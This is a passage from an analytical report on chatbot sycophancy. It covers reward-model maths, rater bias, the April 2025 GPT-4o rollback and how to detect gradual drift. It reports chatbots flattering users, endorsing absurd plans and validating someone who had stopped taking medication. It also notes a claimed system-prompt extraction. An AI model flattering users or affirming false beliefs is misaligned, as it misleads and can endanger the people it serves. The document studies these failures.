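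One of the researchers' own examples supports this view. An overwhelmed user had a report due at five o'clock, hadn't eaten by early afternoon, and asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". One answer told the user to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The other gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. The researchers' classification treated the first answer as disempowering, but the reward model scored it higher, at 0.838 against −0.139. Many people would also prefer the first answer, because it made a small, sensible decision for a tired person who had asked for one.

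The researchers also acknowledge that their automatic grader sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with identical advice because one had added a phrase such as "but you know best". Some of the apparent approval of flattery may therefore be approval of direct, practical help. The two are indistinguishable in thumbs-up data, because users who wanted practical help press the same button as users who wanted confirmation that their neighbours are spies.

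## Why are hostile votes outvoted while a shared bias is not?

A reward model learns from the share of votes each kind of answer receives. A small hostile group can change that share only slightly, but a bias that most raters have can push it past one half even if every vote is honest. Training then makes the winning kind of answer more common.

### From votes to rewards

Developers often train reward models on comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives every answer a reward, r, and assumes that an answer's chance of beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

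P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training works backwards from the votes. If A wins a share P of its comparisons with B, the difference in reward that fits the votes is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose a user states a misconception and the chatbot can either correct it or agree. If raters are honest and choose the correction 60% of the time, the reward for correcting is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the reward for agreeing.

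Now suppose 5% of the raters are hostile and always choose the agreeing answer, while the rest vote as before. The correction's share falls to 0.95 × 60% = 57% and its lead falls to 0.28, but it still wins. If h is the hostile share, the correction loses only when 0.6 × (1 − h) is less than 0.5, which requires more than a sixth of all raters (about 16.7%) to be hostile.

Suppose instead that nobody is hostile, but honest raters choose the correction only 45% of the time, perhaps because many share the misconception or find the agreeing answer kinder. The agreeing answer then earns a higher reward, by ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20.

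Honest votes outweigh the hostile ones in the first case, but they don't cancel them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give a simple formula that shows why. They ask whether stressful working conditions shift paid raters' judgments, which is still a hypothesis, but the formula applies to any bias. The share of votes for an answer is

p₀ + fδ,

where p₀ is the share without the bias, f is the fraction of ratings affected, and δ is how far the bias shifts the chance of choosing that answer. For the hostile raters, f is 0.05 and δ is −0.60, so they lower the correction's share by 3 percentage points. A mild bias that makes everyone 15 points less likely to choose the correction has an f of 1 and lowers its share by 15 points. Hostile raters would have to make up a quarter of the total to do as much damage.

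Careless raters are less of a problem. Somebody who clicks at random chooses each answer half the time, so random clicks pull the share toward 50% but not past it. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) found a similar difference in a simulation. It tested a system that learns to predict people's 0-to-10 ratings by combining the scores of several automatic judges. Random errors of about 3 points did less harm than a consistent shift of up to 2 points or a habit of avoiding extreme scores. When half of the data had such a systematic distortion, the system's predictions explained less than 40% of the variation in preferences.

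The same reasoning applies to thumbs ratings, even though they don't come in pairs. A reward model that predicts the chance of a thumbs-up also learns an average over everyone who rated similar answers.

### From rewards to behaviour

In the next stage, the developer trains the chatbot to earn high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. If this training worked perfectly, the chance of giving answer y to prompt x would become

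π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here π₀ is the starting model's chance of giving that answer, and Z is the number that makes all the chances add up to 1. The constant β measures how strongly the training favours reward. The model hardly changes when β is close to zero, but may change a lot when β is large.

With only two possible answers, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(β × agreement's lead). Suppose the starting model agrees with the misconception 20% of the time, or odds of 1 to 4. The table shows how often it would agree after training in each case, and also when a fifth of raters are hostile.

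| Raters | Votes for correction | Higher reward | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 5 | Agreement at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest, prefer correction | 60% | Correction, by 0.41 | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |
| The same, but 5% hostile | 57% | Correction, by 0.28 | 16% | 6% | 1.5% |
| The same, but 20% hostile | 48% | Agreement, by 0.08 | 21% | 27% | 36% |
| All honest, slightly prefer agreement | 45% | Agreement, by 0.20 | 23% | 41% | 65% |

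With 5% hostile raters, training still makes the chatbot agree less often than it did at the start, though at β = 5 it agrees 6% of the time, up from 3% without them. With honest raters who slightly prefer agreement, by 55 to 45, the same training doubles the rate at β = 5 and more than triples it at β = 10. A preference this small can turn an occasional fault into the chatbot's usual behaviour.

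When a developer instead keeps the highest-scoring of several answers, only the ranking counts, so even a tiny lead can matter. If every agreeing answer scored slightly higher than every correction, the developer would keep an agreeing answer whenever the batch contained at least one. If 20% of the model's answers agreed to begin with, that would happen 67% of the time with five answers and 89% with ten. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, which weakens the effect.

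### The general result

Shapira and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of possible answers. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training then changes the rate of agreement by

Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together, is taken over the starting model's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(βr) than the others.

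Because A is either 0 or 1, the change can also be written as

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the starting rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among corrections. In the last row of the table, at β = 5, we can set the correction's reward to 0 and agreement's to 0.20. Then m₁ is 2.73, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.35. The change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.73 / 1.35, or about 0.21, which takes the rate from 20% to 41%.

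The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees with the misconception. If the agreement rate had started at 1%, it would have risen only to 7% at β = 10. A model that starts out confident of the facts therefore has considerable protection against biased rewards.

When β is small, the direction of the change depends on whether agreeing answers or corrections have the higher average reward. The votes determine this through the measure of bias introduced earlier, the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over pairs of an agreeing answer and a correction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each logarithm is the agreeing answer's reward minus the correction's, so the measure equals the difference between the two groups' average rewards. If it is positive, weak training makes the chatbot more sycophantic.

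In the earlier example, one absurd answer that won only 1% of the time outweighed nine that each beat the correction 60% of the time, which made the average slightly negative. Very weak training would therefore reduce agreement, but stronger training mostly drops the absurd answer and favours the nine mild ones. If the model starts by agreeing 20% of the time, spread evenly over those ten answers, its rate of agreement rises above that once β is more than about 0.1, and reaches 25% at β = 1 and 63% at β = 5. So raters' dislike of crude flattery doesn't necessarily protect a chatbot from the milder kind. Shapira and colleagues also construct the reverse case, in which agreeing answers get a higher reward on average, but a few corrections get such a high reward that strong training favours correction.

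Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, for example if raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Shapira and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds if the bias is large enough compared with the model's errors. Suppose the true and predicted vote shares all lie between 20% and 80%, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average. Agreement is then certain to earn more reward on average if the bias is above 0.02 / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.125, roughly a 53–47 split. A smaller bias could have the same effect, but this isn't guaranteed.

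This bias favours whatever the user already believes, not one side of a debate, so a developer can't remove it by collecting equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing prompts. Two groups of trolls campaigning for opposite sides might offset each other. But if honest users on both sides reward agreement with their own views, they all teach the reward model to favour agreement.

### Tests with reward models

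Shapira and colleagues tested part of this argument with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions in which the user put some pressure on the chatbot, either by tentatively suggesting an answer or by challenging its first reply. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user's view and 64 that put accuracy first.

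The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user had challenged the chatbot's reply. The three reward models gave similar results, so the larger ones were no better in this respect. But the corrections scored higher on most prompts, and we would expect training to make a chatbot more truthful on those prompts.

The researchers then split the prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement or correction. They had the same reward model pick the best of several answers from a second language model. As the number of candidates grew, the winning answers agreed with the user more often on the first group of prompts and less often on the second. We should expect something like this, since the reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the winners. But the answers were new, so its preference wasn't limited to the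 ones used for sorting. The second language model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The instructions to agree may also have made the style more encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. Some prompts had no fact to correct, such as one that asked for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggested blue. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models. Most importantly, the researchers started with finished reward models and didn't vary the votes used to train them. The tests therefore show that a reward model's preference for agreement can affect which answers are chosen, but not that biased raters caused the preference.

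### Adding more raters

Collecting more votes reduces random error, which helps only if most votes tend to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains the classic result, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters decide independently and that each has the same chance of being right. If that chance is above one half, a larger group is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter's chance is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

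The table shows how often a majority would choose the correction in two of the earlier cases.

| Number of raters | 5% hostile (57% of votes for correction) | All honest (45% of votes for correction) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 45% |
| 11 | 68% | 37% |
| 101 | 92% | 16% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
| 10,001 | Almost always | Almost never |

With a few honest raters who slightly prefer agreement, the correction still wins fairly often by luck. With thousands, it almost never wins. If a developer trains on individual votes, the extra raters don't change agreement's expected lead of about 0.20, but they make the reward model more likely to learn that lead.

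Training on majority verdicts is worse, because it exaggerates the bias. If 101 people judged each of many similar pairs, the correction would win only 16% of the verdicts even though it received 45% of the votes. Agreement's lead would grow from 0.20 to about 1.7, and at β = 1 the chatbot would agree 57% of the time instead of 23%. More votes therefore can't fix the problem. Shapira and colleagues instead propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward.

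Raters who do well in general can still be right less than half the time on some kinds of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of trials in which witnesses seem honest but are lying. Prompts that contain an appealing misconception may mislead raters in a similar way. Suppose 90% of prompts are ordinary, and raters choose the better answer 70% of the time on those but 45% of the time on the rest. Their overall accuracy is 67.5%, so a developer who looks only at that figure would see no cause for concern. The theorem also assumes that one answer is correct, which is true of many factual questions but not always of a request for comfort.

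Raters' votes may be less independent than they seem. People who see the same evidence or work under the same conditions tend to make the same mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk estimate how much information this could cost. If N raters work in groups of n, and ρ is the correlation between votes within a group, they are worth about

N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, that is only about 48. Nobody has measured the correlation for RLHF raters, so these numbers are only an illustration. In this model, correlation doesn't change the average bias, but it does mean that a developer with 1,000 votes should be much less confident about the result than the number suggests.

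### Filtering by consensus

User-level removal, which Ju and colleagues tested against trolls, can help or harm depending on what most raters prefer. Suppose everyone in the example rates ten similar pairs. The predicted choice is always the more popular kind of answer, and the developer discards anyone who disagrees with it at least seven times.

When 5% of raters are hostile and the others usually prefer correction, the filter predicts correction. It removes all the hostile raters, along with about 5% of the honest ones, who happened to vote for agreement unusually often. Support for correction rises from 57% to about 62%.

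When everyone is honest but slightly prefers agreement, the filter predicts agreement. It then discards about 10% of raters, all of whom chose the correction at least seven times out of ten, so support for correction falls from 45% to about 42%.

This assumes that every honest rater has the same chance of choosing the correction. If the 45% instead consists of people who always prefer correction, and the other 55% always prefer agreement, the filter removes everyone who prefers correction. A filter that discards individual votes would throw out every vote for the correction even if raters didn't differ.

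Asking more people to check a doubtful label can also create false confidence. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) describe in *JABER* a comparison in which a rater wrongly prefers the longer answer and later reviewers approve the choice because they also like long answers. Suppose the developer starts out thinking the label is as likely to be right as wrong, and assumes that each reviewer is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. After five approvals, the developer would calculate odds of 69 to 1 that the label is correct. But if the reviewers would have approved the longer answer whether or not it was better, their approvals are no evidence that the label is correct.

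Yang and colleagues prove that, under the usual calculation, confidence in a wrong label can become arbitrarily high when the shared bias persists. Their own method tracks both possible explanations for the agreement, that the label is right or that the reviewers have the same bias. It can then obtain a fresh label or a final decision from an arbitrator instead of another approval. This helps only if the new source is less affected by the bias or responds to it differently. In tests where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, the method reduced the expected loss from errors and checking by about 5% compared with a version that estimated correctness and bias separately.

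Another option is to check whether each rater's answers are consistent with one another. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Zampieri and colleagues (2024) point out that consensus filters can remove honest minorities. If most raters come from one side of a war, for instance, a filter may discard the other side's answers about who is winning. Their method shows a language model ten of a rater's labels, has it predict the rest, and removes the rater if the predictions are poor.

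They tried this on two collections of labels for offensive speech. It flagged a rather different set of people than a standard consensus method did, and a language model could predict the remaining labels more accurately. In the example above, it would keep people who reliably prefer correction, but also people who reliably prefer flattery and a saboteur who always chooses the worse answer. It also requires more than ten labels per person, and most chatbot users probably leave far fewer.

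### When a minority can still win

A hostile minority is outvoted only if enough honest people rate the same subject. If honest raters choose the correction 60% of the time, attackers need more than one vote for every five honest ones to win. That is more than 2,000 hostile ratings against 10,000 honest ones, but only five against 20. Hillel and colleagues found that ordinary feedback on unrelated subjects does little to weaken an attack.

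Attackers also need fewer votes when honest raters are almost evenly split. If honest raters choose the correction 51% of the time, a hostile share of 2% is enough to give agreement the higher reward. A shared bias can therefore make an attack easier even when the bias is too weak to change the result by itself.

In the worst case, a single rater can do great damage to some systems that combine people's preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study methods that estimate how much each rater values each feature of an answer. They construct a case in which one rater disagrees with all the others and fakes a strong preference for a feature nobody cares about. If the answers this rater wants have that feature, the false preference can pull the system toward them, because the other raters have no preference about the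 feature to offset it. The result can be almost arbitrarily bad for the group, however many ratings the developer collects. This is a mathematical worst case for particular methods, so it doesn't show that one user could easily do the same to a commercial chatbot.

Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest estimating each rater's preferences separately and taking the median for each feature, since one extreme value hardly moves a median. They also use cautious estimates to allow for uncertainty. Under certain assumptions, raters then gain little from lying. However, the method needs enough data from each person to estimate their preferences, which is difficult to get from occasional thumbs ratings. It also doesn't correct a shared bias, because if most raters value agreement too highly, the median rater does too.

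## How did a flattering GPT-4o pass its tests?

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o in several ways before releasing it. Most of the results were good, and people who tried the new version liked it. Their approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had also trained the model on users' approval.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April 2025, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer OpenAI post on 2 May described the training and the tests. That November, the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

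### What went into the update

The update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI said its early assessment was that each may have helped make the model sycophantic once they were combined.

One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. OpenAI doesn't explain in the post what the primary signal measured.

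Changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. In a made-up example, the existing rewards put a candid answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.4 points toward flattery. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.6 points, so a developer who tested the changes one at a time would never see the flattering answer score higher. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training will make it more common.

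OpenAI was less sure about memory's role. It had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries name only one cause, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Their article appeared about seven months after the release, so it may reflect a fuller internal investigation, but it doesn't describe an experiment that separated this change from the others. OpenAI could have retrained the model several times, leaving out one change each time, but neither of its posts reports such a test. The ratings are the best-supported cause, but we can't tell how much of the flattery they produced.

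It is also unclear whether OpenAI was using ratings in this way for the first time. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, was surprised that it seemed to be, since it had collected thumbs data for a couple of years. Yet OpenAI's first post describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models. Perhaps the company had used them before in another form, or had given them less weight.

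Another possible cause is the system prompt, hidden text from the developer that the model reads before each conversation. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a post by Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the text. According to *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025), his version had instructions to match the user's "vibe" and tone, while the replacement had instructions to be direct and avoid flattery.

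OpenAI's posts don't confirm this wording or list the system prompt among the causes. The company also went back to the old model the day after changing the prompt, which suggests that the new prompt wasn't enough. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), said that once sycophancy has been trained into a model, new instructions can't simply switch it off.

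### What the checks showed

OpenAI trained many versions of the update with slightly different recipes and narrowed them down to the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The released version did well on offline evaluations, including most tests of its behaviour.

None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's own rules, the Model Spec, forbade it. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) points out that the Model Spec tells the assistant to act as a firm sounding board and not "a sponge that doles out praise". OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company hadn't made their work part of release testing.

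OpenAI was also familiar with the risk. In October 2024 Joanne Jang, its head of model behaviour, told the Financial Times about an earlier attempt to make ChatGPT less preachy and more cheerful. The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025) quotes her as saying the result was "maybe overly friendly". Testing for flattery was also feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on its own.

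Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company should have had a test for flattery, but thought the lack of one was only part of the problem. If the version already in use flattered people, the new one might have looked only somewhat worse, and OpenAI would still have had to decide how much flattery was too much.

Georgetown Law also points to departures from OpenAI's safety teams and to a Financial Times report that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. These changes may have made staff less likely to delay a release. But more time for the existing tests wouldn't have helped much if none of them measured flattery.

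Next, OpenAI ran an A/B test of the remaining candidates. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had begun tracking usage closely in early 2023, and by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

A team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the "vibe check" on HH. A member told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

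OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It acknowledges that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but says that hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem but didn't report it as a formal test result. In that case, the people who approved the release might have received a weaker warning than the testers intended.

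OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against good results almost everywhere else. It released HH because the users who had tried it responded well, and later admitted that this was the wrong decision. Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

The mistake is easy to understand, because a few people's vague objections will seem unconvincing beside hundreds of good scores. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, estimated that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before a release, and noted that odd models are common and can be very hard to diagnose. But the good scores weren't hundreds of separate judgments about flattery. A model's results in mathematics and coding have little to do with whether it flatters people, and users may have rated this one favourably partly because it flattered them.

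### Approval as both reward and test

OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as a new reward signal for GPT-4o and as a measure in its A/B tests. If training on users' ratings makes a model more agreeable, that change will look like an improvement in an A/B test that counts the same kind of ratings. Such a test is therefore not an independent check on the reward signal, even though it measures how real people respond to the finished model.

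Testing the model on more people wouldn't solve this, just as collecting more votes doesn't remove a shared bias. With 100,000 independent ratings of each version, a rise in approval from 80% to 81% would almost certainly not be due to chance, but the developer would know no more about why it happened.

OpenAI also used the A/B test to help decide which version to release. If several candidates are about equally capable and differ mainly in how much they flatter, choosing the one users like best will tend to select the most flattering one. This is like keeping the highest-scoring of several answers during training, but with whole models instead of answers. The Times's account of HH fits this explanation, but it doesn't describe how the losing candidates behaved, so we can't tell whether HH was the most flattering.

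The A/B test also measured side-by-side choices and patterns of use. These measures could have revealed other faults, such as frequent useless answers, but they were less likely to reveal flattery, because Cheng and colleagues had found that people whose side was taken gave higher ratings and said they were more likely to return.

OpenAI had also relied on users' preferences to justify earlier updates. Its *Model Release Notes* for August 2024 announced a version of GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, according to experiments and qualitative feedback. The company said it would like to explain exactly how the answers had changed, but was still researching how to measure such changes in detail.

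### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. It expected users to find the changes fairly subtle, and its release notes described them that way. Chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that the update had improved "intelligence and personality". But he also conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for praising excessively, and promised a fix, as The Decoder reported. When a user complained on Friday that ChatGPT had been like a yes-man lately, Altman agreed.

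Over the weekend, people posted examples. One user sent ChatGPT a message full of deliberate spelling mistakes and asked it to estimate his IQ, and it answered 130 to 145. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a user who proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a joke gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. When another user claimed they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

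Some of these users were testing the chatbot, so their screenshots don't show how often it behaved this badly in ordinary conversations. But unlike the people who told Tay to "repeat after me", they hadn't dictated the replies.

OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for two days. By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* says free users got the old version first and everyone had it by late Tuesday.

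### How different was this from Tay?

Microsoft suspended Tay about 16 hours after launch. OpenAI began rolling back HH about three days after it had finished releasing it, and completed the rollback a day later. OpenAI was slower, and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, but the rollback still came within days. The GPT-4o episode is therefore a poor example of flattery building up too slowly for anyone to notice.

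People noticed the flattery quickly because OpenAI combined several changes and released them to all its users within two days. Users could compare ChatGPT's new manner with what they remembered from the week before. If the same changes had arrived in smaller steps over several months, each would have been harder to notice.

Both failures also produced screenshots that people enjoyed sharing. Anyone could read Tay's tweets, but ChatGPT conversations are private, so the public saw only what users chose to post. Users had a reason to post praise they found ridiculous, but less reason to complain about praise they believed. In March, before HH, Altman and other leaders at OpenAI had received a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. These people weren't complaining, but Altman asked colleagues to look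 into their messages.

We don't know whether most users disliked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write only that the most vocal users hated it, and neither of OpenAI's posts gives approval figures from after the release. Jang said in a Reddit Q&A that some people had liked the outgoing, emoji-filled personality. So OpenAI may have withdrawn a model that many users, perhaps most, still rated highly.

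Another possibility is that people liked the flattery at first and then tired of it. The journalist Kelsey Piper compared HH to New Coke, the sweeter recipe that Coca-Cola introduced in 1985. It had done well in taste tests, but customers demanded the old recipe back. Piper guessed that flattering answers win side-by-side comparisons but become annoying when every answer flatters. Her guess fits OpenAI's explanation that it relied too much on short-term feedback, but fits less well with the finding that A/B testers were more likely to return to HH daily. The test may have been too short for the novelty to wear off, but OpenAI hasn't said how long it lasted.

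The usual contrast between the two failures still holds for how they could be detected. If Microsoft had asked a random sample of ordinary users to rate Tay's worst tweets, most would presumably have condemned them. OpenAI did, in effect, ask ordinary users about HH, and they approved. The warnings came from outside the approval measures, first from the Model Behavior team and then from users who complained in public.

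Automatic monitoring can also catch a bad update if it measures the right thing. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of another model, o4-mini, within a week because its monitoring tools had detected a rise in flagged content, a measure that didn't depend on whether users liked the answers. When HH came out, OpenAI's release checks included no equivalent test for flattery.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, argued that people were discussing GPT-4o's sycophancy only because it flattered so clumsily. He expected future systems to flatter more skilfully and be harder to catch.

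People had already complained about a milder version. eWeek's *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* reports that after an update on 27 March, users found ChatGPT relentlessly upbeat and unwilling to challenge even their worst ideas. Altman, too, blamed "the last couple of" updates for the annoying personality. OpenAI nevertheless restored the March version, which staff called GG, because it didn't want to lose that version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding by going back further.

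## Why is gradual drift hard to detect?

HH's flattery was easy to notice because it arrived suddenly. A chatbot could in principle become just as flattering through a series of milder changes, like the March update that OpenAI kept. This gradual change in behaviour across versions is called drift, and it is hard to detect because each step is too small to stand out.

Drift caused by honest feedback is hard to detect because no rater looks suspicious and each change is small. The harm may also appear only after the user has given a rating, and it may affect only some users.

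Inspecting the raters does little to reveal gradual drift, because raters who share a bias agree with one another. If everyone's standards slip together over a year, each batch of ratings will show as much agreement as the last. The developer therefore has to look for drift in the model.

### A jump and a drift

Suppose a developer tests every version of a chatbot on 1,000 prompts, and the current version gives sycophantic answers to 20% of them. Another 1,000 prompts would give a slightly different figure even if the model hadn't changed. For two versions tested on separate random samples of prompts, the standard error of the difference, roughly the typical size of a chance difference, is

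√(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. By a common convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is about twice the standard error, which here means 3.5 points.

The developer would almost certainly notice a jump from 20% to 30%, which is more than five standard errors, but couldn't distinguish a rise from 20% to 20.5%, which is less than a third of a standard error, from noise. The table shows what the developer would see, on average, if sycophancy rose by half a percentage point with every release.

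| Release | Sycophantic answers | Rise since the previous version, in standard errors | Rise since the original version, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 22% | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 24% | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 26% | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 30% | 0.2 | 5.2 |

By the twentieth release, the chatbot is as sycophantic as it would have been after the sudden jump. A developer who compared each version only with its predecessor would probably have approved all twenty. About one of the twenty comparisons would raise an alarm by chance, but repeating the test would probably not confirm it.

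If the developer compares each release with the original version, the rise crosses the threshold at about the eighth release. Even then, the developer has only a 58% chance of a significant result, because luck can make the rise look smaller or larger than it is. Eight releases would take about eight months at the pace of Meta's social chatbot and more than a year and a half at the pace of GPT-4o's major updates.

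The developer could use more prompts, but would need about 100,000 per version for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point rise. Giving both versions the same prompts needs fewer, because differences between easy and hard prompts cancel out. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses this kind of paired comparison to measure sycophancy in different models. In the example, suppose 3% of prompts start to get sycophantic answers and 2.5% stop. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points. That is still too few prompts to reliably detect a half-point rise, but about 17,000 would give an 80% chance.

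Pairing helps less when many individual answers change, which can happen even if the average doesn't. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) tested saved copies of models from different stages of training on the same short moral stories. It supplied the same first verdict for the assistant each time, then had the user object or state an opinion. How much a model yielded and which stories made it yield most could change separately. The average could therefore stay steady while a model went from yielding most on, say, etiquette questions to yielding most on medical ones, and a developer would see this only by keeping the results for each topic.

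### Trends in real models

The best evidence of a gradual rise comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma and colleagues studied conversations that Claude's users had rated. They tracked the share of these conversations with a moderate or severe risk that users would form distorted beliefs or leave judgments and decisions to Claude. That share rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

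The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued for several months, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump. The researchers couldn't attribute the trend to a single cause, and they warn that the mix of users giving feedback may have changed.

Conversations about high-risk subjects became more common, but this doesn't fully explain the rise in potential harm, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Signs that users were vulnerable became more common too. Perhaps people had become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people had started to rate it. Improvements in the model could also have changed which conversations were rated. If Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would leave a thumbs-down about them, and troubling personal conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings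 without becoming more common. The rise may therefore reflect a change in Claude, in its users, or in which users chose to leave ratings.

Testing models on a fixed set of prompts keeps changes in users from affecting the comparison. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave 350 prompts to eight models from three generations of Google's Gemini. The prompts included false premises, requests to approve of bad behaviour, and demands for praise. Another model scored each answer from 1 (not sycophantic) to 5 (very sycophantic). When the models had no special instructions against sycophancy, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 2.01 for Gemini 3.0.

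The change was especially large when users demanded praise for their intelligence or abilities. Gemini 2.0 models refused or corrected the user in 72% of these cases, Gemini 2.5 models in 43%, and Gemini 3.0 models in 63%.

Part of the rise came from a difference in the models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most sycophantic model, and Gemini 2.0 had no Pro version. The standard Flash models show the same pattern, but weaker, with scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.71 for 2.5 and 1.53 for 3.0, averaged over tests with and without instructions against sycophancy. Either way, sycophancy rose in one generation and mostly receded in the next, which isn't gradual drift. Anyone who compared only Gemini 2.0 with 3.0 would have seen little change and missed the worst generation.

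Keough's results also show how a coarse test could hide drift. He derived a pass/fail verdict from whether the model went along with what the user asked. About 94% of answers with a moderate sycophancy score of 3 passed, so a model could slide from 1 to 3 with little effect on its pass rate. One answer passed with a score of 5. The user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow", and the model called the user a visionary. The answer passed because inventing a colour isn't dangerous, so there was no harmful request to detect.

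The choice of judge also affects how much drift is measured. Keough's main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models he tested, and it scored as the least sycophantic. In a matched batch, a judge from another company, DeepSeek V3, gave scores about half a point lower for all three generations, so the Gemini judge doesn't seem to have favoured its own generation. But a developer who switched judges between releases could create or hide a change two-thirds as large as the rise in Gemini 2.5. Scores from a small human panel, made up of Keough, three relatives and one other person, correlated only weakly with the Gemini judge's.

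### Small rises and large declines

There is little sign of a rapid rise in sycophancy across the industry. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages to 54 models from eight companies. In each message, a user described a decision, such as how to invest some money, and mentioned a leaning. Another model then counted the arguments for and against that leaning in each reply.

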